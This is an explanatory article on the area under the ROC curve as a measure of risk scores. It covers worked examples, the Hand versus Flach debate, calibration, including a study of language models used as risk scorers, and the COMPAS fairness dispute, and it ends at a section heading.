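# AUC and the fairness of risk scores: how the choice of metric changes the conclusion

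## Risk scores, ROC curves and the area under them

A risk score is a number that a statistical tool assigns to a person to express the likelihood of an outcome such as rearrest, dropping out of school, or having a heart attack in the next ten years. Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use such scores. By 1923, American criminal justice agencies had actuarial tools for supervising people after conviction, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018).

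People who build or buy a risk score usually judge it by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people by risk without requiring a cut-off. Whether the score is fair to different groups, such as those defined by race or sex, is a separate question, and researchers have several measures for it. Some compare AUCs between groups, some compare error rates, and some check whether the same score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in each group. A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

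### What people do with a score

The simplest use of a score is a yes-or-no rule, such as a judge detaining everyone who scores above a certain number and releasing everyone below it. But Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, point out that people often use scores to decide how much of a service someone gets, how intensive it is, or who gets it first.

Liver transplantation in the United States uses risk scores only to rank candidates. The OPTN, the national network that sets the rules for allocating organs, ranks them by their risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days, using one score for adults and adolescents and another for children under 12. Whether a given score is high enough for the next liver depends on who else is waiting.

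Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allocates housing in a similar way. Two long-term housing programmes receive more referrals than they have places every year (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, 2023), so the department scores applicants from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. The score combines the risks of four outcomes in the following year: an inpatient mental health stay, four or more emergency room visits, a jail booking and homelessness. The cut-off is not the same for everybody, since single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get a place, according to the department's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

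Other agencies sort people into levels. Federal probation officers use a tool that places people under supervision in one of five colour bands, from blue (lowest risk of reoffending) through green, yellow and orange to red. Until March 2020, only people in the blue band qualified for the lightest supervision, which involves less monitoring and fewer restrictions. Under pressure from budgets and caseloads, the courts' administrators then extended it to roughly half of the green band, an estimated 13,655 more people, without changing the scores. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Low/Moderate Risk Policy Change White Paper* (2023) justifies the change on the grounds that about 8% of this group had a new arrest within a year, compared with 13 to 14% of those at the upper end of the green band.

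A score can also set the strength of a treatment. In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton summarise the 2026 American guideline on cholesterol, which ties drug treatment to a person's estimated ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Below 3%, the advice is mostly about lifestyle. From 3% to just under 5%, a moderate-intensity statin is reasonable after a discussion with the doctor. The guideline recommends at least a moderate-intensity statin from 5% to just under 10%, and a high-intensity statin from 10% upwards.

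In all these examples, and from here on, a high score means a high risk of the outcome the tool predicts. Whether a high score is good for the person depends on how it is used. In Allegheny County it may bring an apartment sooner, while in federal probation it brings more visits from an officer. Some authors use the opposite convention. Kallus and Zhou generally use "positive" for the favourable outcome, so in their data on reoffending a positive is someone who did not reoffend. A reader has to reverse their figures before comparing them with most others.

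### The 200-person example

In this invented example, a tool scores 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, for their risk of rearrest. Each person gets a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. Real tools use more than two values, but two keep the arithmetic short. After a follow-up period, we know from the records who was rearrested.

| Group | Score | People | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
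| A | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| A | 0.2 | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| B | 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| B | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Both | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A *positive* is a person for whom the predicted outcome occurred, and a *negative* is a person for whom it did not. *Positive* does not mean good here. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurred. It is 35% in group A, 65% in group B and 50% among all 200 people.

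The *threshold* is the lowest score that counts as high risk. With a threshold of 0.8, 100 people count as high risk, of whom 80 are positives and 20 are negatives.

- The *true positive rate* is the share of positives who score at or above the threshold: 80 of 100, or 80%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of negatives who score at or above the threshold: 20 of 100, or 20%.
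- The *false negative rate* is the share of positives who fall below the threshold. It is always one minus the true positive rate, so here it is 20%.
- The *positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of the people treated as high risk who turn out to be positives: 80 of 100, or 80%.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value agree here only because the numbers are round. The true positive rate divides the true positives by all the positives, while the positive predictive value divides them by everyone above the threshold. In real data the two can differ widely. With the Allegheny housing score, for example, about 16% of the people assessed had a jail booking within a year. Among those who scored 10, 39% did, which is the positive predictive value. They made up 22% of everyone with a booking, which is the true positive rate.

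The false positive rate follows from the same figures. Out of 1,000 people, 160 would have a booking, and about 35 of those (22%) would score 10. If those 35 are 39% of everyone who scores 10, then about 90 people score 10, and about 55 of them have no booking. The false positive rate is those 55 divided by the 840 people without a booking, which is between 6 and 7%.

*Calibration* does not depend on a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs as often as the score indicates. The score is calibrated for the 200 people as a whole, since the outcome occurred for 80 of the 100 people with a score of 0.8 and for 20 of the 100 with a score of 0.2. *Calibration within groups* is stricter, because within each group the outcome must occur as often as the score indicates.

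An older federal probation tool, which officers had to use from 1997, illustrates calibration. It produced scores from 0 to 9, and its developers explained that about 40% of people with a score of 4 would reoffend (between 35 and 44%), as would about 80% of people with a score of 8. They added that the score could not show which people with a 4 would reoffend. Many scores are not meant to be probabilities. A 10 on the Allegheny scale indicates a position in a ranking, so calibration in this strict sense does not apply to it.

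### Building the ROC curve

The true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value all change when the threshold moves. The ROC curve shows the first two at every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that dates back to the Second World War, when the military wanted to know how well radar operators told aircraft from noise, according to the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification*.

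To draw the curve for the 200 people, start with a threshold so high that nobody reaches it and lower it step by step.

| Threshold | Positives at or above it | Negatives at or above it | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 would add no new point to the curve, because nobody scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and the same 100 people would score above it. The curve therefore has three points, joined by straight lines. In general, each distinct score produces one segment of the curve and each threshold produces one corner (Flach 2016, *ROC Analysis*). An agency can also reach the points along a segment. If it wanted to treat 150 people as high risk, it could take everyone with a score of 0.8 and draw lots among those with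 0.2, and on average it would land halfway along the second line.

The slope of a segment equals the share of all positives who have that score divided by the share of all negatives who have it. The first segment rises by 0.8 over a width of 0.2, a slope of 4, and the second by 0.2 over a width of 0.8, a slope of 0.25. Since this example has as many positives as negatives, a slope of 4 means there are four positives for every negative at that score, so 80% of the people with that score are positive, as the table shows.

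A tool that gave everyone the same score would produce a straight diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, with an area of 0.5 under it. A tool that scored every positive above every negative would produce a line straight up the left side and across the top, with an area of 1. The curve for the 200 people lies in between. The region under its first segment is a triangle 0.2 wide and 0.8 high, with an area of 0.08. The region under its second segment is a trapezoid 0.8 wide whose height rises from 0.8 to 1, with an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The AUC is 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80.

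### The same number from counting pairs

We can also get 0.80 without a curve, by picking one positive and one negative at random from the 200 people and checking which has the higher score. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 possible pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the positive has 0.8 and the negative has 0.2, which is the right order. In 20 × 20 = 400, the order is wrong. The remaining 3,200 pairs are ties, with both people at 0.8 in 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs and both at 0.2 in 20 × 80 = 1,600.

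*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines AUC as the probability that the positive ranks higher when ties are broken at random, so each tie counts as half. On average, the positive would come first in 1,600 of the 3,200 ties. Adding these to the 6,400 pairs in which the positive already ranks higher gives 8,000 pairs out of 10,000, or 0.80 again.

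The standard reference for this equality is *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. They wrote for radiologists, who had begun to report the area without a full account of what it meant. Green and Swets had already proved the result for experiments in which an observer is given two stimuli and has to say which one contains a signal. Bamber had connected it with the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Hanley and McNeil brought these results together and illustrated them with 109 brain scans, which one reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the patients, 58 were healthy and 51 were not. Scoring each of the 2,958 pairs as 1, ½ or 0 gave a total of 2,642, an average of 0.893. The area under the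 reader's ROC curve, with straight lines between the points, was also 0.893.

A list that Flach prints, of ten positives and ten negatives who all have different scores, helps show why the area under the curve equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. The curve follows the list down from the highest score, rising one tenth for each positive and moving one tenth to the right for each negative. Every negative then adds a column to the area, one tenth wide and as high as the share of positives who outscore that negative. The first negative on the list has four positives above it, so its column is 0.4 high. The second has six above it, and the last three have all ten. Adding up the columns therefore amounts to counting the positives who outscore each negative and dividing the total by the 100 possible pairs. For this list the count is 80, so the area is,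 by coincidence, again 0.80.

When a positive and a negative share a score, the curve moves up and to the right at once, so it cuts diagonally through the block of tied pairs and half of the block lies beneath it. For the 200 people, the tied pairs at 0.8 fill a block 0.2 wide and 0.8 high, and the triangle under the curve has an area of 0.08. The tied pairs at 0.2 fill a block 0.8 wide and 0.2 high, which contributes another 0.08. The 6,400 correctly ordered pairs fill the 0.8 by 0.8 square below this second block, which has an area of 0.64. The total area under the curve is 0.80.

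For scores that can take any value, the columns become infinitely thin and the sum becomes an integral. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short version of the proof, which starts from

AUC = ∫ TPR(*t*) *f*ₙ(*t*) d*t*,

where TPR(*t*) is the true positive rate at threshold *t* and *f*ₙ is the distribution of scores among negatives. In words, AUC is the average true positive rate when the threshold sits at the score of a randomly chosen negative. But the true positive rate at that threshold is simply the chance that a random positive scores higher than this negative, and averaging over all negatives gives the pair probability. Hanley and McNeil stress that the argument needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

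The pair count uses only the order of the scores. If the tool printed 9 and 3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, every pair would give the same result and the AUC would still be 0.80.

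## Why AUC became the usual measure for risk scores, and what it leaves out

### How AUC spread

The theory behind ROC curves comes from work on detecting signals in noise, such as Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's *The Theory of Signal Detectability* (1954). By the 1980s radiologists were using the curves, and the area under them (AUC), to compare ways of reading scans. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) traces the measure's later move from medicine to machine learning. Medical researchers at first treated AUC as a statistic with a margin of error, and ran a significance test before claiming that one diagnostic method beat another. Machine learning researchers adopted AUC in the late 1990s because they were unhappy with accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, and a useless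 rule can have high accuracy if the outcome is rare. By 2004 one machine learning paper was calling AUC "provably superior" to the error rate, and the significance tests had mostly dropped out of use.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used AUC to judge classification rules, including about half of all papers that used ROC curves. In British and EU retail banking, the most common measure for credit scorecards was the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1.

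Public agencies then adopted AUC too. Most validation studies of the risk tools that judges use at sentencing report only AUC as a measure of performance, according to a 2022 review that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite. In child welfare, Allegheny County has used a screening tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. One version had an AUC of 0.76 for predicting whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and a similar tool in Los Angeles County had an AUC of 0.83. More than half of American public high schools had some kind of early warning system by 2016, and the developer of Wisconsin's dropout system used AUC to choose its model. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues think agencies often misuse AUC, but other researchers disagree.

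### The case for AUC

An agency often has to judge a score before it knows where the cut-off will be. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give the examples of a medical test meant for several clinics with different patients, and of a credit score that a bank will use under economic conditions nobody can foresee. When federal probation changed its cut-off in 2020 but not its scores, any error rate calculated at the old cut-off went out of date, but the AUC did not. An agency that uses AUC also doesn't have to state how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Hand (2009) remarks in *Measuring classifier performance* that this is hard to do even in banking, where one might expect the costs to be known. And since nobody has to choose any settings, two analysts with the same data get the same figure.

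AUC does not depend on the base rate either, as long as the distribution of scores within each group, positives and negatives, stays the same. Suppose the 200-person example had 1,000 negatives instead of 100, with one in five of them still scoring 0.8. The positive would score higher in 64,000 of the 100,000 pairs and tie in 32,000, so the AUC would still be 0.80. But the positive predictive value at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 80% to 29%, because 200 negatives would now score 0.8 alongside the 80 positives. Some researchers prefer precision-recall curves for rare outcomes because those curves reflect this fall. An estimate of AUC is also less certain when there are few positives, although its expected value does not change.

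AUC also has a fixed chance level. A tool that scores people at random has an expected AUC of 0.5 on any data set. This makes it easier to compare results from different places, according to *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, by Baker, Bosch and colleagues. Accuracy has no fixed chance level. Among the 1,100 people just described, a rule that calls nobody high risk is right 91% of the time, while the score with a threshold of 0.8 is right only 80% of the time. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the useless rule, whose AUC is 0.5.

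Finally, AUC suits tools that rank people. If an agency has places for some share of applicants, and every share from none to all is equally likely, then the average share of positives who get a place is

π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC,

where π is the base rate. Hand gives this formula for screening programmes. For the original 200 people it comes to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a lottery and 0.75 for a perfect ranking. The weak point is the assumption about shares. A housing department usually has a fair idea of how many flats it has, and if it knows the number, it can simply count how many positives the score would reach.

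### Halving every score

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether they are right as probabilities. Suppose each score *s* is replaced with *g*(*s*), where *g* is any strictly increasing function, meaning that *g*(*a*) is greater than *g*(*b*) whenever *a* is greater than *b*. Every positive and negative stay in the same order, or stay tied, so each pair contributes the same 1, ½ or 0 as before and AUC does not change. The whole ROC curve stays the same too, because the people at or above a threshold *t* on the old scale are exactly the people at or above *g*(*t*) on the new one.

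The word "strictly" matters here. Rounding scores into a few bands can create new ties, and that can change the AUC.

Halving every score keeps people in the same order, so the AUC in the 200-person example remains 0.80. But the outcome still occurs for 80% of the people whose score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, and for 20% of those whose score fell from 0.2 to 0.1. The halved scores add up to 50 expected rearrests, when there were 100. An agency that kept a threshold of 0.5 would now treat nobody as high risk.

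Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply the same halving to the scores of a tool that ranks people perfectly and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. Some medium-risk people then fall into the low band and high-risk people into the medium one, while the AUC stays at 1. Under the cholesterol guideline, halving a patient's ten-year risk from 8% to 4% would change a statin from recommended to optional.

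Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. If the tool gave all 200 people a score of 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them are positives, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Good ranking and poor calibration occur together in practice, even when nobody halves the scores on purpose. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) report a clear case in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They gave 17 language models ten facts about a person from a US census survey, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer "above $50,000". For comparison, they trained two conventional statistical models (logistic regression and XGBoost, a set of decision trees) on data from 1.5 million other people in the survey.

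To measure calibration, they sorted the scores into ten bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's average score and its actual share of high earners. A result of zero means perfect calibration by this measure. "Tuned" in the table means the developer had trained the model further to follow instructions.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% |
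| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B, untuned | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 2B, untuned | 0.62 | 0.14 | 45% |

Fourteen of the 17 language models had a higher AUC than logistic regression, but all 17 were much worse calibrated. The tuned Gemma 7B ranked people fairly well but gave almost everyone a high score, so at a threshold of 0.5 it was right about only 37% of them. The untuned Gemma 2B had the smallest calibration error of the language models but was the worst at ranking. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUC, but the untuned one was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average and the tuned one was overconfident by 22.

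When Cruz and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a probability as a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, its calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUC slipped from 0.85 to 0.83. Anyone choosing between the two versions by AUC would have kept the badly calibrated one. GPT-4o mini is an old model by now, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result shows that a model can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated.

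An agency with outcome data can correct this kind of fault by replacing each score with the share of people at that score who had the outcome. But it first has to detect the fault, which it can't do from AUC.

### Hand's objection

In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that AUC has a deeper flaw when people use it to compare tools that will sort individuals into high and low risk. His argument starts from the costs of errors. Suppose a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*, so that with *c* = 0.8 a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. For a person whose true chance of the outcome is *p*, the expected cost of treating them as high risk is (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected cost of treating them as low risk is *p*(1 − *c*). The first is smaller when *p* is greater than *c*, so the best threshold for a calibrated score is *c*.

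An agency that does not know *c* can still give each plausible value a weight, work out the loss from errors at the best threshold for that value, and take the weighted average. Hand proved that AUC amounts to an average of this kind. The problem is that AUC's weights depend on the tool, because each value of *c* gets a weight equal to the share of people whose calibrated score is *c*.

In the 200-person example, half the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2, so half the weight falls on *c* = 0.8, half on *c* = 0.2, and none on the case where both errors are equally bad. With *c* = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.8, each of the 20 false positives counts as a loss of 0.8 and each of the 20 false negatives as a loss of 0.2. The total loss is 20, or 0.1 per person, and no other threshold gives a lower one. The loss per person is also 0.1 with *c* = 0.2, so the average is 0.1. Hand's formula for the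 average, 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), gives the same value: 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

A second invented tool scores the same 200 people. It gives 60 of the positives a score of 1 and gives the other 140 people the same score, 0.29, because 40 of them are positives. Its AUC is also 0.80, because 60 positives outscore every negative and 40 tie with every negative. But the weights behind this 0.80 are 30% on *c* = 1, where missing a positive counts for nothing, and 70% on *c* = 0.29. The weights have changed because the tool is different, even though nobody's view of the two errors has changed.

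Although the two tools have equal AUCs, the better choice depends on how false positives and false negatives are weighted. If a false positive has a weight of 3 and a false negative a weight of 1, the weighted total of errors is at least 80 for the first tool and only 40 for the second. If the weights are reversed, the first tool's total is still 80, but the second's is 100.

The ROC curves of these two tools cross, and researchers knew before 2009 that AUC can mislead when curves cross. Crossing is common. Hand cites a 1998 comparison on ten data sets, only one of which had a model that was best at every threshold. His own objection is that AUC uses different weights for different models, which he compares to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. Hilden had explored a closely related problem in 1991, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos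 later acknowledged.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every tool. Ideally, the researcher chooses them based on knowledge of the problem. As a default, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest at *c* = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The H-measure runs from 0 for a useless tool to 1 for a perfect one. With the default weights, it is about 0.41 for the first tool in the example and 0.45 for the second.

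AUC and H can also rank tools differently. Hand's example uses two models of whether bank customers would turn out good or bad, one based on facts such as age and number of children and the other on home value and outgoings. The second model had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are poor and the gaps are small, so the example shows only that the order can change.

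The default weights were poorly suited to rare outcomes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report hearing from one researcher whose positives made up 2.4% of the data and from another with 0.032%. Missing a fraudulent card payment can cost a bank thousands of dollars, while a false alarm may only require a phone call, so it makes little sense to treat equal costs as the most likely case. They proposed a default that peaks at *c* = π, the base rate, so that missing a rare positive counts as much worse than a false alarm.

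### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that the user picks the best threshold for every value of *c*. They think this is far too optimistic, because users may never look at a ROC curve, and a threshold that was best on the test data may not be best later.

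They suggest a different way to average. Pick one of the scored people at random, use that person's score as the threshold whatever the costs are, and treat all values of *c* as equally likely. Under these rules the two errors count equally on average, and the expected share of people whom the tool misclassifies is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

For a given base rate, this error rate is the same straight-line function of AUC for every tool, so the standard of comparison doesn't change from tool to tool. Both tools in the example have an error rate of 0.10 + 0.25 = 35%. Even a perfect ranking would misclassify 25% of people, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

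Flach and colleagues also question whether the H-measure is much of an advance. They show that it is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and say that Hand's default weights are no less arbitrary than treating all costs as equally likely.

So AUC can be coherent, but this defense assumes that agencies set thresholds without regard to costs, which few would do. In 2013, Hand and Anagnostopoulos kept the objection but restated it without mentioning costs. They argued that if a 90% chance of the outcome is a likely cut-off for one tool, it should be just as likely for any other tool that does the same job. They made an exception for screening, where an agency selects a certain share of people and that share determines the threshold. AUC is coherent there, although they doubt that every share is ever equally likely.

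The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Using a random person's score as the threshold is the same as selecting a random share of the people, so the 2011 reply and the 2013 exception describe the same situation. Neither side disputes that AUC is a sound measure of ranking. Hand's objection therefore matters little for a waiting list but a great deal for a tool with fixed cut-offs, such as the cholesterol guideline. In a follow-up, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise users to start from what they know about the conditions of use, choose a method of setting thresholds to match, and compare the expected losses. This advice seems right, and it means an agency that knows its costs or its cut-off has a better measure available than AUC.

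### What counts as a good AUC

Reports often label AUC values with words such as "strong" or "moderate." The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a US Justice Department report on the tool federal prisons use to predict reoffending, calls an AUC of 0.714 or more strong and one of 0.639 or more moderate.

The odd decimals probably come from Cohen's *d*, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. If the scores of positives and negatives both follow bell curves of the same width, those values correspond to AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.714. The labels therefore restate a general convention for effect sizes and are not based on what happens to people in prison.

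Others set different thresholds, and even criminal justice agencies disagree on the labels. In a 2020 report for the US Department of Education on predicting trouble at school, the research firm Mathematica treated an AUC of 0.70 or more as "a strong model fit", according to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, wrote in 2021 that a model with an AUC above 0.60 can tell two classes apart "fairly well". For men's general reoffending within a year, the prison tool's scores from the first assessment had an AUC of 0.709. The Justice Department called that moderate in its report, but it would be strong by the school report's standard.

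The school report cited a 2005 article by Rice and Harris on converting between AUC, Cohen's *d* and correlations. Baker and colleagues checked the article and found no recommended cut-off. They defend AUC in general but see no good reason to set in advance one value that is good enough for every use, because the consequences of errors differ too much between uses.

Percentages can mislead in a similar way. In 2019 the prison tool's developers described it as "15% more predictive" than other criminal justice tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the other tools' average. An AUC of 0.78 is 15% higher than one of 0.68, but a useless tool already has an AUC of 0.5. On the Gini scale, where a useless tool scores zero, the same two tools score 0.56 and 0.36, a difference of 56%.

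## Equal AUC within each group as a claim of fairness: the COMPAS dispute

Agencies also use AUC to answer accusations of bias. They compute it within each group, comparing positives only with negatives from the same group, and treat equal values as evidence that the tool is fair to each group. In a 2020 report that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote, the US Justice Department called its prison tool, PATTERN, "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal.

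The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS draws on 137 questions, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of its use in a New Mexico jail. Its score for general reoffending runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

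### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses the score to decide whom to release while they await trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to court records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for the 7,214 people with at least two years of records.

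The reporters needed a threshold to compute error rates, and they chose 5, so medium and high scores both counted as high risk. Northpointe's own user guide says that agencies are more interested in people with medium and high scores than in those with low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
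| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

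In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had forced three risk levels into two. They also recalculated the error rates with a threshold of 8, using a slightly smaller sample. The false positive rates fell from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grew from about two to about three. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites that ratio as evidence that ProPublica's choice of threshold had not exaggerated the disparity.

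### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan answered ProPublica in a report. *Response to ProPublica*, the company's page presenting the report, rejects the charge of racial bias and names two properties that the report claims COMPAS has, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity".

*Accuracy equity* means that the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. Northpointe supported its claim of accuracy equity with the AUC and ROC curve for each race, computed from ProPublica's data. *Predictive parity* means that the positive predictive value, the share of high-risk labels that are correct, is the same in both groups. In ProPublica's table, the values are close but not equal, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies a rule chosen for its overall accuracy to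 the same scores and finds a similar pattern, with values of 68% and 66%.

Northpointe also dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge has a defendant's risk score and wants to know how likely a new arrest is. The false positive rate is calculated among people who had no new arrest, and the judge cannot yet know who they are.

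The two sides divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica found 805 Black defendants who scored 5 or more and had no new arrest. They make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 who scored 5 or more. For white defendants the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. Black defendants therefore do much worse by ProPublica's measure, the first share, and slightly better by Northpointe's, the second. ProPublica confused the two in its published reply when it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified"; the correct figure is 37%.

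### The argument from equal AUC

Accuracy equity, taken as a defense against the charge of bias, depends on an argument with three premises:

1. AUC measures how accurate a risk score is.
2. COMPAS has the same AUC for Black defendants as for white defendants.
3. A tool that is equally accurate for two groups is fair to both.

If all three premises are true, COMPAS is fair to both groups. Northpointe used both this argument and predictive parity to defend COMPAS, but the Justice Department's remark about PATTERN relies on this argument alone.

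### Is AUC a measure of accuracy?

One tool can have a higher AUC than another but lower accuracy, meaning it labels a smaller share of cases correctly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show this with two invented tools that each rank five positives and five negatives and label the top five high risk. The first has an AUC of 0.84 but labels only six of the ten people correctly. The second labels eight correctly, but its AUC is only 0.64 because it ranks a negative first and a positive last.

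Both sides in the COMPAS dispute blurred the distinction between ranking people correctly and classifying them correctly. Northpointe accused ProPublica of presenting a ranking measure as a percentage of correct predictions. ProPublica replied that it had called the measure an indicator of "predictive accuracy", and that Northpointe had used the same phrase in its own validation study. Measured as the share of people classified correctly, accuracy in ProPublica's table is 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

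The AUC here also measures how well COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest some people than others for the same conduct, COMPAS could rank people well by their chance of a new arrest but less well by their chance of committing a crime. Flores and colleagues list this reliance on new arrests as one limitation of their analysis.

The premise is therefore acceptable only if narrowed to the claim that AUC measures how well a score ranks people by the recorded outcome.

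### Are the AUCs equal?

The AUCs within each group are close to one another in every analysis, including ProPublica's. ProPublica reported concordance, a measure similar to AUC that accounts for how soon people reoffend. Northpointe had reported the same measure in its earlier validation study.

| Analysis | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, concordance | 0.623 | 0.625 |
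| Northpointe's earlier study, concordance | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Flores and colleagues, AUC for any new arrest | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Flores and colleagues, AUC for a new violent arrest | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Flores and colleagues tested the difference in AUC for any new arrest and found that it was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the AUCs are equal. For their sample of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of error of about 0.03 on the difference. The AUC for Black defendants could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 lower to 0.04 higher than the AUC for white defendants. These differences are small, and nothing in these data suggests that COMPAS ranks Black defendants much less accurately.

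ProPublica disputed this, pointing out that smoothing had hidden differences between Northpointe's ROC curves, which should have corners because the score has only ten values. This objection does not affect the AUCs themselves, because curves can differ even when the areas under them are equal.

ProPublica also compared likelihood ratios. This ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how much a high-risk label raises the odds that a person will reoffend. At a threshold of 5, it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The label raised the odds more for white defendants, but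 not enough to offset their lower base rate.

A gap in likelihood ratios also does not show that a tool ranks people less accurately in one group. In the 200-person example, with a threshold of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 in group A and 2.2 in group B, but the AUC is 0.747 in both. Group A has 35 positives and 65 negatives, which make 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive has the higher score in 20 × 60 = 1,200 pairs, and 1,000 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,275 = 0.747. Group B has 65 positives and 35 negatives, so it also has 2,275 pairs. The positive has the higher score in 60 × 20 = 1,200 of them and 1,000 are ties, which gives the same AUC.

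### Does equal accuracy make a tool fair?

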